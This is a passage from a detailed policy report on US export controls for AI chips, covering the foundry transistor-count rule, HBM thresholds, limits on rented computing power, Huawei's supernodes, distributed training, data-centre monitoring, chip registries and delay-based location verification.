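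The other two ways depend on the transistor count of the final package. The foundry can attest to the count if it packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packagers can attest to it. The limits on the count differ by year and by whether the package contains HBM.

| Export completed in | Limit with HBM (billion transistors) | Limit without HBM (billion transistors) |
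|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | No separate figure in the preamble |
| 2029 or later | 30 | 40 |

Nobody has to count actual transistors:

Approximated transistor count = transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

The packager adds up the results for all the dies in the package. The count reflects how many transistors could fit on the silicon, which a foundry can work out without opening the design file.

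### A phone processor and an AI chip from one production line

Suppose a foundry makes a 120-square-millimetre phone processor and Nvidia's 814-square-millimetre H100 on the same 5-nanometre-class line. Published estimates put the peak density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the phone processor would have about 17 billion transistors and the H100 about 112 billion, though the H100 actually has 80 billion.

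Both chips are made on processes well below 16 nanometres, so the foundry must presume that they are AI chips. If MediaTek designed the phone processor, MediaTek's approved status overcomes the presumption. Nvidia's approved status also overcomes it for the H100, but the ordinary test then applies, and the H100's total processing performance (TPP) puts it in 3A090 anyway.

If the phone processor comes from a start-up that is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry or an approved packager can clear the chip by attesting that the package has about 17 billion transistors. A start-up with a chip the size of the H100 could not get such an attestation, even if it said the chip was slow. But if the phone-processor start-up used an unapproved packager, the foundry would have to treat its processors as AI chips too.

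The effect on buyers depends on who owns them and where the chip is going. Shipments to China require a licence, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States.

BIS can impose all this on a factory in Taiwan or South Korea through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad comes under US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS holds that nobody can make advanced chips without US tools, so in practice the rule covers every leading foundry outside China. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026 while formally repealing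 most of an earlier plan to license AI chips worldwide.

### The November 2026 changes

Some chips that need an export licence can fall under the transistor limit. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would still need a licence for China because of its performance density. But each die would measure only about 204 square millimetres, which BIS's formula converts to about 28 billion transistors, so an approved packager could truthfully attest that it was under the limit.

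In November 2026, BIS stopped foundries and packagers from using a transistor count to overcome the presumption for many designers. The change covers designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. For them, only approved or authorised status counts, according to a Korean newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). 이 describes the aim as stopping Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. BIS's stated reason, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to give the US government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

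The change nearly bars Chinese companies from having chips made abroad without a licence, because BIS does not accept companies headquartered in China as approved or authorised designers. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor from 2025, has 19 billion transistors and is made on a 3-nanometre process. An approved packager could have cleared it under the original rule. If Xiaomi ordered the same chip from a foreign foundry today, the foundry would need a licence to deliver it.

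### The objection that most of these chips have nothing to do with AI

Manufacturers have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for more than a decade, and they make chips for phones, laptops, cars and network equipment with these or newer processes. CSIS warns that the rule reaches further than the industry expected, since BIS could refuse a licence for a slow chip only because nobody on its lists would vouch for it. Foundries have also been more cautious than the rule requires. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to be packaged in Chinese plants, even when the packager was approved.

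BIS replies that few harmless chips need a licence. Designers in Taiwan and the qualifying countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and they can avoid the licence requirement by agreeing to the reporting. BIS expected only 375 extra licence applications a year. This reply is fairly convincing for the rule as it stood in 2025, because even an unknown designer could clear an ordinary chip by using the right packager.

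The reply has been weaker since November 2026. A Malaysian company designing a small chip for cars now needs BIS to approve the company itself, however few transistors the chip has. 이 reports concern that Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packagers, six of which are on the approved list, will lose business. BIS could reduce the burden by setting a second, much lower limit for these countries. A 5-nanometre chip with the H100's performance density falls below a TPP of 1,600 at about 82 square millimetres, or 11 billion transistors by BIS's formula. A smaller chip would need a higher performance density than the H100's to come under 3A090.

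### High-bandwidth memory as a second marker

HBM is easier to recognise than a fast processor because thousands of vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, connect the memory dies in each stack. Ordinary computer memory chips rarely need these wires.

The December 2024 rule that made HBM a controlled product also added new foreign direct product rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). These matter because two of the three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, while the third, Micron, is American. The rule controls memory that supplies more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. Each of the H100's five stacks supplies 670 gigabytes a second from about 121 square millimetres, or 5.5 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each of the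 sixteen memory chips on an RTX 5090 supplies 112 gigabytes a second from about 168 square millimetres, or 0.7. With a gap this wide, an ordinary memory chip is unlikely to reach that threshold soon.

BIS also restricts the equipment that Chinese factories can buy to make advanced memory, but its first definition of that memory was too narrow. The December 2024 version used dimensions from an industry roadmap, which turned out to be theoretical and did not match real memory chips. Six weeks later, BIS loosened the dimensions and added a test for whether a memory die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. A factory cannot easily avoid that test if it wants to make HBM.

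HBM is less reliable for recognising the processors themselves, because the chips from Groq, Cerebras and Taalas don't use it. The transistor count works better for these. Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion transistors, which exceeds every limit in the table, although its TPP is unclear. A Groq 3 stores 500 megabytes on the chip, which takes 24 billion transistors at the usual six per bit, not counting any used for arithmetic.

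### How the markers age

Chipmakers fit more transistors into the same area with each generation, so smaller and smaller chips reach a fixed transistor count. The densities below are published estimates for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Peak density (million transistors per square millimetre) | Largest die below 30 billion (square millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | about 29 | about 1,030, larger than a single die can be |
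| 7 nm | about 91 | about 330 |
| 5 nm | about 138 | about 217 |
| 3 nm | about 200 | about 150 |

Phone processors are already close to the transistor limit. Apple's grew from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023, or about 17% a year, and MediaTek's top model of 2024 has 29.1 billion. At Apple's growth rate, MediaTek's 2027 model would have about 47 billion, over that year's limit of 35 billion for chips without HBM. The makers' counts can differ somewhat from counts under BIS's formula, but not by enough to change the result.

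BIS could raise the transistor limits faster, as it did with the MTOPS limits in the 1990s, but then more AI chips would pass. A 5-nanometre chip with 50 billion transistors and the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 7,000. In the 1990s officials wanted to free whole computers on general sale from controls, whereas the foundry rule has to separate chips at the factory, where a small AI chip and a large phone processor can have the same number of transistors.

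The transistor limits hardly matter for large companies, because approved designers do not have to meet them. The rule therefore increasingly depends on trust in the company. MediaTek designs phone processors and has also won work on Google's AI processors, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Its approved status covers both kinds of chip, so BIS relies on MediaTek to report each chip's performance honestly.

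The lists also need upkeep. Authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS moved the date to 31 December to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process applications (BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026)). After that, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and the status will expire 180 days after the application. If BIS has not decided by then, even a designer in an allied country will have to rely on the transistor count.

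The foundry rule assumes that anyone who wants an advanced chip must go to one of a few foundries that depend on US tools and customers. CSIS notes that US controls would reach less far if the American lead in technology shrank. A Chinese foundry has no reason to file attestations with BIS. LineShine's designers have not named the source of their HBM. A September 2026 DIGITIMES roundup reported that Chinese researchers had outlined a route to chips below 3 nanometres without the most advanced lithography machines, though an outline is far from a working factory. The November 2026 rule also gives Chinese designers of phone and car chips, who might have preferred TSMC, a strong reason to order from foundries in China. Those orders would help pay for factories that BIS cannot supervise.

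## Clusters and data centres: controlling the total instead of the chip

Most of the rules so far apply to individual chips, but a developer's AI capabilities depend more on how much computing power it can use at once, whether or not it owns the chips. ByteDance used more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre, according to Morales (2026), *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The British operator, Nscale, had a contract with a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. BIS presumes it will refuse licences to send B200s to China, but ByteDance could use these chips without bringing them there.

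BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A control on chips alone therefore did not cover anyone who rented them remotely.

Adding up TPP also closes the loophole of splitting an H100 into ten small chips to avoid 3A090, since the total stays the same. BIS has tried twice to regulate the total.

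### The country quotas of January 2025

Until 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed to stop China's military and intelligence services from getting even small numbers of advanced chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the aim of controlling where in the world anyone could build a cluster large enough to train a leading model. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country.

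The rule then eased the requirement by destination. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its existing restrictions on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Everyone else got a quota measured in total TPP. The last column converts each quota into H100s.

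| Buyer outside the partner group | Limit (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | about 1,700 |
| A whole country, under ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | about 50,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | about 40,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | about 320,000 |

Purchases by vetted companies did not count against the country's quota. A government could also get its quota raised by up to 100% if it gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Vetted companies from the partner group, such as the large American cloud firms, could build in most of the world but could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any single country outside the group.

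BIS set the company limits by estimating how large a cluster the biggest training runs would need, then subtracting about a year's growth. The limits rose eightfold over two years on a schedule published in advance, which is a better design than the late, irregular increases in the MTOPS limits or the fixed 4,800 threshold in 3A090. The country quota was less strict than it sounds, because 50,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed could do in two weeks the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4.

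The rule also covered gaming and workstation cards that go to China under the notice procedure. Sellers had to say whether the cards would go into a cluster and, if so, the cluster's total TPP, neither of which can be determined from how the seller markets the cards.

The quotas were never tested in practice, so nobody knows whether BIS could have kept count. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments had objected. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026. A quota on installed chips also requires reliable records of chips that break, leave the country or change hands, so that they can be subtracted from the total.

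### The November 2026 rule: 12 million TPP

The replacement rule covers rented computing power. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It took effect on 19 November 2026.

An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 total TPP. Dividing by the TPP of each chip shows how little hardware that is:

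12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 750 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips of the kind in Nvidia's current racks

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway, at about 36,000 TPP each, total 72 million TPP, six times the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 total 32 million. But a customer renting 750 H800s, just under the limit, could complete the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3 in about five months. The limit makes it hard to train a new frontier model on rented American chips, but still allows customers to train smaller ones.

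The licence requirement also applies after the sale. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or BIS may restrict future exports to them. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule sets no minimum for American content, so a server built abroad counts if it contains a covered chip.

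Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid a limit on the total if the buildings are "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting the sites together reverses the 2006 approach, which rated an Ethernet cluster no higher than its fastest computer.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers together, because BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one part of its explanation and for "companies" in another. On the first reading, a data centre could provide ten Chinese firms with 10 million TPP each without a licence. On the second, the same data centre would be at more than eight times the limit.

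The rule's limit on total performance depends on telling chips apart, because it covers only chips that 3A090 already covers and computers that contain them. Nvidia's H20 is still outside 3A090. A foreign data centre could install 20,000 H20s for Chinese customers, totalling 47 million TPP, and the new rule would not apply because the exporter would not be shipping any covered chips.

The other is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But the same B200 can switch between running a recommender and running a chatbot, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs a great deal of computing for both. The operator has to find out what its customer is running, which it cannot tell from the chip.

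BIS therefore requires exporters, data centres and foundries to investigate who owns their customers, including indirectly. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters also need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

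### Huawei's answer: more chips, faster links

Totals matter within China mainly because its best chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes up for this by linking more of them. Huawei sells its Ascend AI chips in "supernodes", groups of chips joined by links fast enough that software can treat them as one machine.

Nvidia does the same on a smaller scale. Its GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 B200s, which run somewhat faster there than in ordinary servers and have a TPP of about 40,000 each. According to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), Nvidia's copper links lose signal and become unstable beyond about a metre, which limits the group to one rack. Huawei uses copper inside each cabinet and optical fibre between cabinets, so it can link many cabinets.

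The totals below are calculated from the speeds the makers give. The total for the largest system assumes that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

| System | Chips | Total TPP (million) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2.9 | about 180 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, with Ascend 910C chips | 384 | 4.9 | about 310 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 8 | about 500 |
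| Huawei Atlas 950, largest version | 8,192 | 64 | about 4,000 |

Each Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 7,800, half that of an H100 and well below the 12,800 of Huawei's own 910C. Huawei put its effort into the links between chips. Its Lingqu protocol cuts the delay of a single hop from two microseconds to 200 nanoseconds and offers 15 times the bandwidth of traditional network protocols, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

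*Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) overstates the result by calling the 1,024-chip machine several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144, the rack announced to follow the GB200. Nvidia advertised 1.2 exaflops at 8 bits for that rack, while the 1,024 Ascend chips reach 1 exaflop. Only the 8,192-chip version would be several times faster, and its chips fill 128 cabinets, compared with one for Nvidia's.

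This approach uses more electricity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts and an NVL72 about 145. By those estimates, Huawei's system needs more than twice the power for the same TPP. Chinese buyers accept this because they can't freely buy the alternative, just as Shenzhen accepted the LX2's poor efficiency at AI arithmetic.

陶 reports that more than 750 of Huawei's 384-chip systems were in commercial use by the summer of 2026. In September, Huawei put the number of 910C supernodes at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of these have 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 chips with a total of 4.9 billion TPP, more than six times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country by 2027.

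Since 30 November, Huawei has also rented out Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). A rule about American chips in foreign data centres affects Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad, but not foreign customers who rent from Huawei.

Ascend systems are the strongest argument for a treaty to count TPP rather than chips. A cap of 1,000 chips per data centre would allow almost 14 NVL72 racks but forbid a single 1,024-chip Atlas 950, which has a fifth of their total TPP. A cap in TPP would measure both on the same scale, but it would not account for the links between chips. A thousand chips linked by Lingqu have the same total TPP as a thousand of the same chips on ordinary Ethernet, but would train a large model much better.

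### Training one model at many sites

A limit on the total in one place matters less if developers can train in several places at once, as the largest already do. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across multiple data centres. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that local limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect the sites. Companies this large can pay for dedicated fibre between their sites, which carries far more data than an ordinary internet connection.

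Training over the internet needs a different method from the usual one, in which chips exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, one set of corrections takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Computing each step might take only seconds, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a way round this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to several hundred steps, then sends only the change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, apply the average to a shared copy and resume training from there. Later versions compress the changes by keeping only the largest and storing each in a few bits. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so doubling the number of sites does not double the progress.

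The table compares the best-known runs of this kind with ordinary ones. For all but the last two, the number of operations is six times the number of weights used per token times the number of training tokens, which is the usual rule of thumb. The last two are outside estimates.

| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, November 2024) | Over the internet, on up to 112 H100s on three continents | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
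| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | Over the internet, by about 20 participants with eight GPUs each | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | One cluster | 671 billion, 37 billion per token | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Microsoft's data centres | Not published | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | xAI's data centres | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B's training run was about a fortieth the size of GPT-4's and a thousandth the size of Grok 4's. Internet training runs grew eightfold in the 16 months between the first two rows, but two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier.

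The size of these runs mostly reflects how much hardware the participants brought. A government could bring much more, and could lay its own fibre between sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that while large training runs are legal, developers will do them in a few big data centres because that is efficient, so the small scale of distributed training today is weak evidence of what would happen under a treaty that banned large runs.

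Judging by computation alone, such training could use hardware that no chip threshold covers if the model were the size of GPT-4. Running at a fifth of their peak speed, about 40,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 D gaming cards, which can be exported to China without a licence or notice, could do GPT-4's training computation in 100 days. Matching Grok 4 in the same time would take about a million of these cards, which is within the range that IAPS thought Chinese buyers could stockpile over a decade.

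Memory is the harder problem. Every site must hold a complete copy of the model, and training typically needs about 12 bytes for each weight, or some 860 gigabytes for a model the size of Covenant-72B. That takes at least 36 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and those cards must swap data at every step through their slow slots. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites but not within them. An organisation using uncontrolled cards would therefore need many small, well-built clusters rather than borrowed home computers.

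Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because separate machines can generate the model's attempts at tasks. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights released in May 2025, learned from attempts that contributors generated around the world, though it started from an already trained model. H20s, workstation cards and inference-only chips would all suit this work, so the share of development that needs tightly linked AI chips shrinks as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

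### What a data centre shows from outside

A large data centre is difficult to hide because nearly all the electricity its chips use becomes heat that must leave the building. Analysts can count the cooling units in satellite images and measure their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. From that, they can estimate the power supply and the number of chips. Building permits, new substations and the pace of construction help confirm the estimate.

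Epoch AI, a research group, used this method in a November 2025 survey of 13 of the largest American AI data centres. The sites had a combined capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts and roughly 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A 2025 survey of 500 AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues relied mainly on public reports and covered an estimated 10 to 20% of global capacity. The largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts. These surveys show that outsiders can estimate the size of a giant site if its owner isn't hiding it, but each survey missed an estimated 80% or more of the world's AI computing power.

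Colossus's power comes to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else on the site. An analyst who finds cooling for 150 megawatts can infer that a site has room for about 100,000 chips of that generation, but its total TPP is much less certain because chips differ in efficiency. By the estimates above, an NVL72 delivers about 20 TPP per watt and a CloudMatrix about 9.

Heat also doesn't reveal what the computers are doing. LineShine's 42 megawatts would suggest about 35,000 H100s, but its 16-bit performance matches that of only about 11,000, and much of its work is scientific simulation. A Bitcoin mine of the same power also has rows of fans. Power use over time might reveal more, because the chips in a training run tend to start and stop together. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify the work from power readings alone if a state was trying to deceive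 them, since the operator could run other calculations to smooth out the pattern.

A data centre's size is a useful sign that it could host a frontier training run, but less so if the run is split between sites. In 100 days, about 58,000 of the B200s in Nvidia's racks, running at 40% of their peak speed, would do as much computation as Grok 4's training used. They would draw about 120 megawatts, which only around 140 data centres could do in 2023. If the run were split between 20 sites, with 30% more chips to compensate, each site would draw less than 8 megawatts, and around 500 data centres are bigger than that.

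Satellite imagery is no use for enforcing the November 2026 rule. At the 12-million threshold, 750 H100s draw about 0.9 megawatts, and the equivalent in NVL72 racks draws 0.6. A site that size fits on one floor of an office building, and satellite images would not distinguish it from any other small server room. BIS can enforce the limit only through contracts, company registers, customs records and informants.

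Inspectors who can enter a data centre have better options. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could log its chips' work, and inspectors could re-run a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. No such trusted data centre exists yet, and both governments would have to be confident that it would not leak their secrets.

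Another of their proposals would restrict how the chips communicate instead of checking how they were used. Like the exemption that BIS floated in 2023, it would allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips, but only a very slow connection out of each group. That connection could carry a chatbot's answers but would be far too slow for the corrections that chips exchange in ordinary training. The proposal requires only small changes to existing hardware, along with physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code. As low-communication training improves, though, the outside connection would have to get slower, and at some point it would slow down the chatbot as well.

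## Chip registries and location checks

BIS can enforce a limit on a data centre's total performance only if it can find out which chips are inside. A chip registry would help by recording each chip and its owner from manufacture to disposal. No government is publicly known to run one for AI chips, but several of the parts needed for one already exist.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A registry needs a unique identifier for each chip. Makers give their products serial numbers that an inspector can read in seconds, but anyone can print the same number on a second board. Repair shops can also move a processor to a different board, as Chinese workshops do with gaming cards, and the board's number then identifies the wrong chip.

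A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. The maker stores a private key in the silicon and gives the registry the matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number to sign with the private key, then tests the signature against the public key. Replaying an old signature fails because the number is new each time. An owner also can't pass off one chip as two, because both signatures would match the same registry entry. Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, according to Ansari, although the company designed the feature for cloud customers who share hardware.

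A chip's silicon can also identify it, because two chips from the same production line differ slightly in ways the maker can't control. When a block of SRAM powers up, for example, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern is nearly the same every time for one chip but differs from chip to chip. Engineers call a circuit used this way a physical unclonable function. The chip can rebuild its private key from the pattern when needed, so it doesn't have to store a key that an attacker could find while the power is off. Ansari cites work that raises the idea of using these functions to identify AI chips but calls for more research on their security.

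The factory or packaging plant would enter each chip in the registry before shipping it. Few plants can make advanced chips, so this is the easiest point to control. The maker would then record the first buyer, and each owner would report a resale, a move to another country or a breakdown. Some companies used to do part of this by hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run and followed every sealed crate to its destination, which was expensive and open to abuse.

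Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If an owner registered 1,000 chips at one site and secretly sold 50 of them, an inspector who asked to see 50 chips picked at random from the registry would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one that was gone.

Broken chips make a registry harder to keep accurate. If 2% of 10 million chips failed in a year, owners would report 200,000 failures, and inspectors could not tell from the paperwork which reports were true. The registry would need the dead chips back, or good evidence that they had been destroyed, before it closed their entries.

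### Any chip can have an identity

None of this depends on what a chip computes. A key works the same way in a GPU, the LX2 or Taalas's fixed-model chip, and it takes up almost no room. Ansari describes a published design for a block that does a related job, checking signed licences, with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari suspects that protecting the block against attacks would take more, but even a hundred times as many would be only 0.005% of the H100's 80 billion.

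Ordinary CPUs can be individually identified too. In 1999 Intel gave the Pentium III, a processor for personal computers, a serial number that software could read. The technology worked, but people objected to having it in their own computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel agreed to ship the chip with the number switched off, then dropped it from later processors.

If matrix units spread through ordinary processors, inspectors will still be able to tell one chip from another, but it will no longer be clear which chips belong in the registry. A chip's key can't resolve this, because it proves only which chip is responding. Inspectors also won't see a gap in the records if a chip was never registered.

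Most proposals borrow their definition of an AI chip from export law. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, covered chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090, according to CSIS. Scher and Thiergart would also single out AI chips as US export controls do. Countries would first declare the chips already in use, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure that none were taken away. Ansari describes two more proposals for international agreements. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would cover "state-of-the-art AI chips", so negotiators would have to decide which chips qualify. Ramiah and colleagues would put the serial numbers on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, so that no government could quietly alter the records.

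A registry based on 3A090 would have the same gaps. It would leave out Nvidia's H20 and any chip with a TPP just under 1,600. A registry of everything in 3A090 could also include products that nobody meant to track, such as the RTX 5090. That card's TPP of 6,704 is above the level at which BIS wants notice even of gaming cards, although the Act's supporters insist that the Act doesn't cover gaming cards.

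### How many chips each definition would bring in

Makers don't publish full counts of data-centre AI chips. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Sales have grown much since, and Google, Amazon and AMD now ship their own chips in large numbers, so 10 million a year is a reasonable guess for 2026. For comparison, Jon Peddie Research counted shipments of about 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024, and market trackers counted roughly 260 million PCs.

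The last column below assumes that one registered chip in a thousand needs somebody to investigate it in its first year.

| Chips to register | New entries a year | Investigations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | about 10 million | 10,000 |
| Data-centre AI chips and desktop graphics cards | about 45 million | 45,000 |
| Data-centre AI chips and all PCs | about 270 million | 270,000 |

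Following up on 270 million records would be harder than storing them. In 2002, the Commerce Department was about 700 checks behind on the computers it had to track in China. Gaming cards would also be harder to track than data-centre chips. Cloud companies and universities own most data-centre chips and already keep inventories, whereas gamers sell old cards to strangers online and would have to report each sale.

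Registering the graphics cards would also add little to the computing power the registry covers. A mid-range gaming card has a TPP of about 1,000, so 35 million of them total about 35 billion. Ten million data-centre chips would total 200 billion if they averaged 20,000 each, which is probably low for 2026. Including the cards would therefore multiply the entries by four and a half but raise the registered performance by less than a fifth.

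Extending a registry to workstation cards with large, fast memories, such as the RTX Pro 5500, would be easier than extending it to gaming cards, because workstation cards sell in much smaller numbers. A registry that started from the foundry rule's presumption would include some phone processors, and phones sell by the billion.

### What the existing controls have missed

Export controls have no such record to rely on. In the CSET interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those were all H100s, their total TPP would be about 7 billion, close to that of the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats the exact volume as unknown. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators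 on 3 December 2026 that the smuggling occurs.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. It also cites a New York Times report that a market vendor in Shenzhen was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million. In cases like the Indian one, the first sale can look lawful, and the problem starts when the chips are sent on to another country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to detect this.

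US authorities have tried tracking shipments instead. In August 2025 Reuters reported that they had secretly put location devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) took the report as a sign that the controls were not working. A device can expose one smuggling route, but investigators have to suspect the shipment first, and they can't use the device to track the chips once somebody has separated the two.

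### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification would have the chip itself supply evidence of where it is. The usual proposal depends on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed answer takes to come back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

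If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 on the way out and 5 on the way back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner has promised to keep it there. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer in less than 26 milliseconds. The island of Hainan, much nearer, is still almost 2,000 kilometres off. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore rules both out. (Light is faster through air than through glass, and a cheat with a perfect radio link could stretch the 1,000 kilometres to 1,500, which is still not far enough.)

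Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, since it must lie inside all of their circles. Owners can add delay, which makes a chip look farther away, but they cannot remove any. Forwarding the question from a decoy computer in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't help, because the round trip to Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds. To fool the check, someone would have to extract the chip's private key and have the decoy answer with it. GPS lacks this protection, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* preferred timing, even though timing is far less precise than GPS.

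Real networks make the circles bigger because cables take detours and routers add delay. Each extra millisecond the chip spends signing its answer adds another 100 kilometres. CSET put the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond and is too coarse to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to prove that a chip was in Vietnam, while even a rough measurement is enough for Singapore.

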